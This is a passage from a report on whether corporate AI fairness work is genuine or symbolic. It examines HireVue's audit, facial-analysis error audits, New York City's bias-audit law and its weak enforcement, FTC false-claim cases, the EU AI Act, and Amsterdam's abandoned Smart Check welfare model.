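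The case fits the theory only partly, because the team built a working tool and was not just for show. If Hao is right, Facebook worked on a problem it could address without too much harm to itself, instead of one it could not. In November 2023 the company, by then called Meta, broke up the team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that assesses recorded job interviews. In 2019 a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's analysis of applicants' faces. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped this analysis. It also published the results of an outside audit by ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, and quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

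Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit did not support such a broad claim. The auditors had examined only one use of the software, an assessment for people early in their careers, and not the facial analysis that had prompted most of the criticism. HireVue also required readers to accept restrictions on sharing the report before they could download it, which made it harder for others to compare the audit with the publicity.

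HireVue did, however, do substantive fairness work when it dropped facial analysis, because this changed how the software judged every later applicant. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that facial data no longer added enough to justify the public's concern. Readers of the announcement could easily have credited the audit with a change that critics did more to bring about. They could also have concluded that auditors had cleared all of HireVue's assessments, when the auditors had looked at only one.

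### What people inside companies report

Some of the harshest descriptions of fairness programmes come from people who work on fairness. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 30 people from universities and companies who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One called the language of fairness "simply external lip service" that gives way to economic aims. Another said that many big companies do "responsible AI shenanigans" for marketing, then move on to the next new thing. These are opinions from people who care more about fairness than most of their colleagues do, and some may have been describing companies they had never worked for.

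Ali and colleagues show more of how this happens through interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. Coworkers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch, ethics staff couldn't overrule the product managers, who controlled the time and money. Companies also judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, so teams got no credit for making a model fairer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

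A director at one large company told researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

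Sometimes a team believes it has checked for fairness when it has checked something else. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners, of whom 11 used ordinary performance measures as a stand-in for fairness and only three reported explicit fairness measures. Suppose a tool assesses 900 men and 100 women, and is right about 99% of the men and 59% of the women. A team could sincerely report the overall accuracy of 95% as a good result for everyone. Six of the practitioners treated fairness as negotiable, and four called it a core value.

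*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of them reported that responsible AI had a lower priority than other development work. In regulated fields such as finance and personnel, companies often signalled a commitment by making fairness tests a formal requirement, but rarely supplied the support or expertise to carry them out. This closely matches what Edelman's theory predicts. Practitioners in several studies worried that their own work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

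### The case for imperfect commitments

The same review also contains good evidence against cynicism. In studies from before 2023, developers often discovered bias by chance or tested for it only after a public complaint. Later studies describe regular testing procedures, specialist staff and checks at the design stage. Some companies now include documenting model performance in employees' performance targets. If empty policies often become routine practice, critics who dismissed them may have judged too early.

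Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and most of the studies rely on what practitioners told interviewers. Practitioners may have learned to talk about fairness more fluently without doing much more about it. But they also complained freely in these interviews, so the reported progress seems unlikely to be only a change in how they talk.

Edelman thought that symbolic structures can come to have real effects. A company that appoints an equal opportunity officer to satisfy outsiders has still hired someone to work on equal opportunity. She may find allies, learn where the problems are and ask for changes that nobody intended when the post was created. Ali and colleagues describe AI ethics staff in much the same way and reject the view that their work is simply "ethics washing". The staff they interviewed sometimes got products changed, but this depended heavily on personal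 relationships and could put their careers at risk.

A public commitment gives such people something to quote. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, which they said conflicted with its AI principles. *Time* reported in August that the employees had received no meaningful response, and six months later Google dropped the pledge on AI weapons mentioned earlier. The principles strengthened the employees' argument, but the employees had no power to enforce them. But Google had to drop the pledge publicly, so people could see what it had given up.

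The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that companies do misuse talk of ethics, but that critics who reject ethics altogether lose the moral reasoning they need to explain what is wrong with the companies. She was mainly defending moral philosophy, but a similar argument applies to companies' ethics teams. If critics call every fairness programme ethics washing, a manager gains no more credit for an expensive programme than for a leaflet, and will probably choose the leaflet. This is the problem of cheap signals again, but here critics cause it by making good and bad programmes look alike.

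The most encouraging evidence comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies in the published results. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the software and added software from two more companies.

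| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, original test | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the original study had error rates of 1% or less for lighter-skinned men in both tests, so nearly all of the improvement narrowed the gap between the groups. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, did much worse in August 2018 than Face++ and Microsoft, and worse than IBM. This suggests that naming companies publicly helped, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier, and the named companies may have worked hardest on the kind of pictures they expected the researchers to use again.

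Outsiders chose the test and published the bad results, so the credit doesn't belong to the companies' own displays of fairness. Publishing only overall accuracy would have concealed the problem, because Microsoft's original software was right 94% of the time across all the pictures. The companies repaired their products within months, which benefited the women whose faces the software had misread, whatever the companies' motives. The quick repairs suggest that the companies cared about more than appearances, though fixing the software may have been the cheapest way to improve appearances.

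Better accuracy also didn't settle whether software should guess people's sex at all. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw this feature and one that guessed emotions, which an audit of error rates could not have required it to do.

### Telling a substitute from a first step

An empty fairness programme can look identical to a genuine one when it is announced. The difference shows in what the organisation later lets the programme do.

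Funding is the most basic sign of whether a company is doing real fairness work. Fairness staff need engineers' time and often new data, and when companies didn't fund these, people interviewed by Ali and colleagues sometimes tried to persuade product teams to pay from their own budgets. A programme that can collect data and test a system without asking other teams for money is more likely to find problems. How much funding to expect depends on the company's size. A startup with ten employees won't have a fairness department, and its founder may test the product herself.

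Authority over launches matters more than budget, because a well-funded team can still produce reports that nobody follows. A few of the interviewees worked at companies where every new product required an impact assessment and sensitive products needed a committee's approval. By contrast, Facebook's tool was optional, and the Axon ethics board described earlier could only advise. But counting blocked launches would be a poor measure, because a team that fixes problems at the design stage may rarely need to block anything. The interviewees had better experiences when product teams consulted them early.

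The best evidence of fairness work is what an organisation changes after a bad result. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the organisation did not implement. A company that publishes an unfavourable figure, explains what it changed and then publishes a second figure from the same test lets outsiders follow its progress. The two rounds of tests on facial analysis let outsiders do this for Face++, IBM and Microsoft, though the companies didn't volunteer. Amazon instead disputed the researchers' methods. A company may be right to dispute a test, but it should then be able to show the results of a better one.

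Pay and promotion also show whether fairness is more than a display. If a manager loses a bonus for launching late but nothing for launching a biased product, the company's statement of principles is unlikely to change her decision. One interviewee thought that making fairness one of the company's main performance measures would have "changed everything". But a team with a fairness target may concentrate on the measure and neglect whatever it leaves out.

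Outsiders can rarely see budgets, launch decisions or bonus rules, and they can also miss good work. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams because people found them loaded, and instead said she was there to help make a better product. If she succeeded, applicants or customers got fairer treatment, but the company might have had no fairness programme that outsiders could see.

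## Do disclosure laws and penalties for false claims make the signals honest?

An employer that gets a bad result from a voluntary audit can keep it private. A law can remove that option by making every employer publish its results, and it can also punish companies for false claims. New York City has tried compulsory publication in hiring, and the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against a company that advertised its facial recognition as free of bias. The European Union plans to make suppliers of high-risk AI meet legal requirements before they sell it.

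### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. It requires an independent bias audit no more than a year old, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The law doesn't set a passing score, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be sued under other discrimination laws.

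The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Black women. The 2020 audit of pymetrics left these combinations out. The auditor must also state how many people of unknown sex or race the tool assessed.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the gap that matters most to applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men.

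An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's own sample audit, which covers 2,571 people of known sex and race, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is that of Native American women, at 0.789. The sample includes only 17 of them, so the auditor could omit the ratio. The exception has a sound statistical reason, since selecting one more of these women would raise their ratio to 0.90. But it also means an employer might never have to publish a ratio for a small group that its tool rejects year after year.

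Employers have the most freedom in deciding whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it. The city's rule defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each would need an audit. Another employer renting the same software could avoid the audit by weighting all three equally, and applicants can't see the weights either employer uses.

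The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, or have a job with the employer or the vendor, or a financial interest in either. But the employer still chooses and hires the auditor. Pollution auditors in Gujarat worked under a similar arrangement when they reported false readings.

### Few employers published anything

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents that the law requires. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job-seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

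These figures leave open whether the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might use one but give it too little weight for the law to apply, or might have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

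The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply, had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Because the students didn't submit applications, they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The law had been in force for less than five months, and more employers may have complied later.

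Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told the same research group in interviews that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail that rule. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer in the researchers' earlier collection had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers don't know why.

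Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 50 employers have good results and 50 have bad ones. If 15 of the first group publish and only one of the second does, 15 of the 16 published audits look good, even though half the tools failed. Averaging may also explain some of the high ratios. The city allows auditors to combine data from several employers, and gaps in different jobs can cancel out.

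An employer whose hiring software does badly in a bias audit may have a financial reason not to publish the result, because it could help someone sue. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. But New York City can fine an employer that uses such software without publishing the audit results. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts separately, so a year of illegal use could cost about $547,500.

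If an employer that didn't publish had a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine, not publishing would cost it $5,475 on average. If publishing raised the risk of a $365,000 settlement by two percentage points, it would cost $7,300 on average, so an employer that cared only about money would not publish. With a 10% chance of the fine, not publishing would cost $54,750 on average, and the same employer would publish. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the law's effect depends on the city's ability to find violations.

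### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

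Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one, so the 17 potential violations don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies were at fault. The state's auditors also didn't prove that any violation had occurred.

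The 32 companies are also unusual in that they had at least tried to comply, or wanted to look as if they had. The city took them from lists, by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The review therefore couldn't detect an employer that used a covered tool and published no audit, which is the more serious violation.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. The state's auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's public information line, about automated hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

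The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations is unlikely to find them. Timko and Schmidt say the department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

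Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. His administration's first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) also listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's main interests and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

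The POWER Act, a bill the mayor announced in October, would let New Yorkers sue companies over unfair business practices. Another bill, the UNCAP Act, would let the department act more quickly against companies that take unfair advantage of consumers, but it may not help job applicants, because they aren't buying anything. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could produce better evidence than the city has now.

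### Do applicants read the audits?

Local Law 144 was supposed to work partly through applicants. They would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then choose better tools. There is no direct evidence that real applicants do this.

The Cornell students' experience suggests that few could. They often failed to find the documents within 30 minutes, after clicking through 17 pages on average in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers put them in website footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits turned out to be audits. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

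Finding an audit didn't help much either. The researchers identified 13 different reports and judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers didn't have to explain, for instance, that a lower impact ratio means a larger gap between groups. Even a reader who understood the numbers would have no figures for human recruiters to compare them with. A Black woman might prefer a human recruiter if a tool's ratio for Black women is 0.75, but the recruiter's ratio could be 0.65, and no law requires the employer to publish it.

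The small number of complaints is also consistent with applicants not using the audits, but the faulty complaint system makes it poor evidence.

Job-seekers sometimes react to employers' statements about equality, though not always as intended. *Null Compliance* cites a field experiment by the economists Andreas Leibbrandt and John List, who found that equal-opportunity statements can discourage applicants from racial minorities. Those statements were a sentence or two in a job advertisement, so they were much easier to notice than a table of impact ratios in a PDF.

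The law could still work if applicants don't read the audits, as long as journalists, lawyers and researchers read them on their behalf. The Cornell group and the American Civil Liberties Union both collected audits, and the city used their lists for its review, but they could collect only what employers had posted. The law also affects employers directly, because they have to ask what their software does before they can have it audited. The researchers think the law is most likely to change the industry this way, and the employer that stopped using such tools for New York jobs is an example. Whether that employer now treats those applicants more fairly depends on how biased its human recruiters are.

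### Advertising "zero bias"

Disclosure laws penalize companies for withholding required information, while consumer protection law penalizes them for false or unsupported claims. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision of advertising that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". The company also claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

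The FTC said that IntelliVision had no evidence for either claim. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology undermined both claims. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people. The FTC also said that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that nobody could fool the system with a photograph or video.

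IntelliVision settled the case, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. It lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The order didn't include a fine, but the company could have to pay penalties for breaking it.

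The rule that companies need evidence before they advertise is more useful than a ban on lying. To show that a company lied, an agency would have to prove that the software was biased and that the company knew. In this case, the agency only had to show that the company lacked adequate evidence. The rule also covers honest but careless companies, which have to test their software before they advertise.

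But the rule works best against specific claims. A claim of "zero bias" is almost impossible to prove and can easily be checked, so a sensible lawyer would advise against it. "We are committed to fairness" is much safer, because no test could show it to be false. If companies respond by making their advertising vaguer, the public will see fewer false claims but won't learn much more about the systems. Companies could instead publish modest, accurate figures, but the FTC's order doesn't require any other company to do so.

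The deterrent is also weak. A company that makes an unsupported claim for the first time risks legal costs, bad publicity and having to promise to stop. In the earlier signalling example, an unfair firm stopped lying only when the expected fine exceeded the value of public acceptance.

The FTC took the same approach in April 2025, when it announced a settlement with Workado. The company had advertised that its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53% on general text. Like IntelliVision, Workado had made a precise claim that outsiders could test. But the case was about accuracy, not fairness, so it isn't evidence that regulators regularly pursue false fairness claims.

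### What Europe's mark will mean

The EU's AI Act goes further than New York's law because it sets requirements for the systems themselves. It treats hiring, credit scoring and several other uses as high-risk. Suppliers of systems for these uses will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

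A supplier will have to put the CE mark, familiar from toys and phone chargers, on each high-risk system before selling it. By adding the mark, the supplier declares that the system meets the Act's requirements. Suppliers of hiring tools carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside inspector, so the mark is more like a company's own word, backed by the threat of a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Many people would probably assume that someone independent had checked the tool, as the Swiss interviewees wanted.

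The mark also doesn't include any results. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.95 and one with a ratio of 0.75 could both carry it, and an applicant may never see it, because the employer buys the software. She may benefit more from two other parts of the Act, which don't require her to understand a statistical table. Employers will have to tell her that they are using a high-risk system to help decide about her, and in many cases she will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision.

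Technical standards partly determine how strictly suppliers must deal with bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of Europe's standards bodies, explains that Article 10 of the Act requires suppliers to look for bias in their data and reduce it but leaves much of the technical detail to these bodies. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

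The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, will define measures of bias and requirements for assessing and reducing it, according to *European standards supporting the AI Act* by CEN-CENELEC, the organisations writing the standard. The draft was still in development in 2026, while a related standard on quality management had reached a formal vote.

According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording could sensibly exclude intended differences, such as a warehouse test that favours people who can lift. It could also let a supplier exclude a harmful bias by writing a specification that permits it. The hospital algorithm described earlier predicted costs, as specified, but its predictions still put sick Black patients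 at a disadvantage. Since the summary uses the word "includes", the final version may cover other kinds of bias too.

People outside the industry may find European standards hard to check, because large companies are heavily represented in the bodies that write them and readers usually have to pay for the finished documents.

### Making silence informative

New York's disclosure law has so far made the signals only slightly more informative. The published audits use a common formula, and many of them probably wouldn't exist without the law. But employers have mostly disclosed as little as the law allowed, or nothing at all. Readers can't tell how a published audit compares with the ones employers kept private, or what it means when they find no audit.

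*Null Compliance* suggests changing the law so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. It also suggests a public register with a standard format. If an employer used such software and didn't appear in the register, anyone who knew about the software could report a violation. Applicants would still need to find out that the employer used the software, so the notice to them would remain important.

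Their other proposals involve harder choices. A minimum impact ratio would stop employers from publishing a very bad result and changing nothing. It would also encourage vendors to aim for 0.8 and ignore everything else, and current federal hostility to the four-fifths rule could make the minimum difficult to defend in court. Protecting employers from lawsuits based on their own audits would remove a reason to hide those audits, but people rejected by the audited tools might lose their best evidence.

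Other US states have mostly not copied New York's audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, or using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that will require notices instead of audits from October 2027. The notice must name the tool and describe its purpose, the personal data it uses and their source. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which would probably have been more useful to them than the tool's name. Connecticut courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, so employers will have a reason to run tests but won't have to publish the results.

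California legislators have considered regulating the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of one bill, AB 1405, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. This could hurt auditors who do careless work, whereas New York's fines fall on employers. The 2025 version of another bill, SB 813, was riskier. It allowed private organisations approved by the state to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate to defend themselves in some injury lawsuits. A certificate that protects a company in court is worth much more than one that only impresses customers, so companies with unsafe systems would have more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

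## Why does real fairness work sometimes fail to win acceptance?

The people affected by an AI system may still not want it after an organisation has tested it for bias, corrected what it found and consulted them. They may object to its purpose, to being judged by a machine, to having no say, or to the definition of fairness its builders chose. Amsterdam faced all of these objections when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

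### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people but find more of the applications with serious errors.

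The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the childcare benefits system. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

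Amsterdam's team trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age. The team also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

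City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council had three main objections: the model treated facts such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory; it processed a lot of personal data to find a few irregularities; and the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The team removed age and some other variables but carried on.

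Tests on recent applications then showed that the first model was biased. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

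The team corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation now counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. The team did the reverse for cases that hadn't deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

Before trying the model on live applications, the city described it in the public Algorithm Register. The *Researchworthiness* entry says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics", and that it is better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate. The entry still made both claims in September 2025, although it also listed the model as out of use.

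The pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, supported neither claim. By the journalists' account, Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often.

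The city's own account, from Open Research Amsterdam, is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is easier to check because they published their figures. But they had to rely on the city to run their tests, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The city may also be right that the bias was uncertain. If the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in ten, for example, a 22% gap between men and women could easily be due to chance in a pilot of this size.

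The extra investigations were easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city had set the score for flagging someone too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model overestimated how many people needed investigating. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising the score.

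In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model didn't discriminate. Paul de Koning, the project's manager, had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Objections to the purpose

Two months before tests revealed the bias against migrants, the Participation Council asked the city to stop, so those results can't explain the council's opposition. It argued that running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

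That argument is weaker than it sounds, because caseworkers already read every application. If Smart Check had worked, fewer people would have faced an investigation. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also wanted the checks to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

But the council's members doubted that the city should put its effort into checks at all. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, and other advocates wanted it to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients face whenever their circumstances change, and officials' distrust of them. Equal error rates would not have helped with any of these.

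Their distrust of investigators is also much older than AI. In 1984 a single mother in the Netherlands lost her benefits after a neighbour who worked for the welfare office secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won them back in court. Someone who remembers such cases may want the city to stop these investigations, and see a fairer way of choosing whom to investigate as only a small improvement.

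Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly picked out might only receive an unnecessary letter.

Ragnedda and Ruiu, who used the health-cost algorithm to show how a model can predict the wrong thing, propose adding a "power test" to audits. An auditor would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. They argue that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy.

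Amsterdam would do fairly well on control, because it built the model itself and let outsiders examine it, but less well on the other questions. City staff had worked on the project for about two years before presenting it to the Participation Council. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, while the people it wrongly flagged would bear the stress and delay of an investigation.

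The power test doesn't settle whose answer should win. Welfare recipients know best what an investigation is like, but other residents pay for the benefits and have a legitimate interest in correct payments. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have standing to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it, which is less than a veto. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the algorithmic fairness expert Hilde Weerts says it is a difficult question whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. She suggests they might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

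### Being judged by a machine

Other people accept the purpose of a decision but don't want a machine to make it. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, tested this in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 university employees. Three of the five experiments compared the same personnel decisions made by people and by an algorithm, with these average fairness ratings on seven-point scales:

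| Participants | Decision | Made by people | Made by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 online workers | Promotions or layoffs | 4.92 | 4.21 |
| 197 students | Performance reviews | 4.35 | 3.87 |
| 1,654 university employees | Promotions, layoffs and pay | 3.52 | 3.35 |

The online workers expected an algorithm to consider numbers such as hours worked about as much as managers would, but to give less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude (4.53 against 5.43 for managers). They objected that it would leave out what mattered about a person, even though they thought it would consider more factors in total than managers would.

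Newman and colleagues call this perception reductionism. People believe that an algorithm turns their qualities into numbers and can't account for how those numbers fit together or what caused them. The students felt this even though they had read that the algorithm would evaluate videos in which employees put their year's work in context.

An applicant for welfare might have the same worry about Smart Check. Suppose she has had four addresses in two years because she left a violent partner. The model's data would include the number of addresses but not the reason for the moves. The model could misjudge Dutch and non-Dutch women in this way equally often, and so look fair in the city's tests, but she would still feel misjudged. Kersing (2026), a dissertation on data-driven welfare, similarly describes how such technology can make dealings with the state impersonal and alienating, and argues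 that it can't replace human judgement and empathy.

The field experiment is the most realistic of the five, and it found the smallest effect. The employees knew their university was about to change its personnel practices, and they read about a new process that many large universities were supposedly considering. The algorithm lowered perceived fairness by only 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 among the online workers. Only about 16% of the staff the researchers contacted took part, so the result may not hold for the rest.

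The researchers also varied what the process would measure. Employees rated it 0.28 points fairer when it considered leadership, attitude and potential than when it considered profitability, hours and completed projects. Replacing the algorithm with people raised the rating by 0.17 points. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance, but an employer that wants staff to accept a process should probably consider what it measures as well as whether people or an algorithm carry it out.

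The researchers did not tell participants in any of the experiments that the algorithm was free of bias, despite the paper's title. The experiments show that people have reasons other than bias to dislike algorithms, but not how much those reasons would matter to someone who knew that her manager was prejudiced. The interview experiments by Koch-Bayram and colleagues suggest that people who have experienced discrimination may mind an algorithm less.

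### Explanations, human reviewers and appeals

If people think an algorithm ignores what matters, an obvious remedy is to explain what it considers. Newman and colleagues tried this with 213 students preparing for a recorded interview they believed could lead to job opportunities. Some learned only whether an algorithm or a personnel professional would score them. Others also read what the evaluator would look for, including past accomplishments, vocabulary, facial expressions and tone of voice.

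The extra detail made the human evaluator seem fairer, by 0.46 standard deviations, but did not make the algorithm seem fairer. The researchers conclude that people doubt whether an algorithm can interpret the right information even when it has it. That may be true, but the details were also poorly suited to reassuring people. Many people would rather not learn that software was scoring their facial expressions, though they expect an interviewer to notice them.

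Explaining a person's own result seems more promising than publishing details of the algorithm. Piercy and Baumler's participants responded well to a reason for the decision, while published details of the algorithm made no significant difference on average in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. An applicant who is given a reason learns what counted against her and may be able to correct or dispute it, whereas a description of the software covers only how it treats everyone. However, these experiments differed in many other ways, and none compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

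Adding a human reviewer may not help much if the algorithm still makes the first decision. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people to judge how a company set its annual bonuses. The company used one of four processes: an algorithm alone, an algorithm whose result staff could adjust by up to 10%, staff who could consult an algorithm, or staff alone. Participants rated the two staff-led processes 0.47 standard deviations fairer than the two algorithm-led ones.

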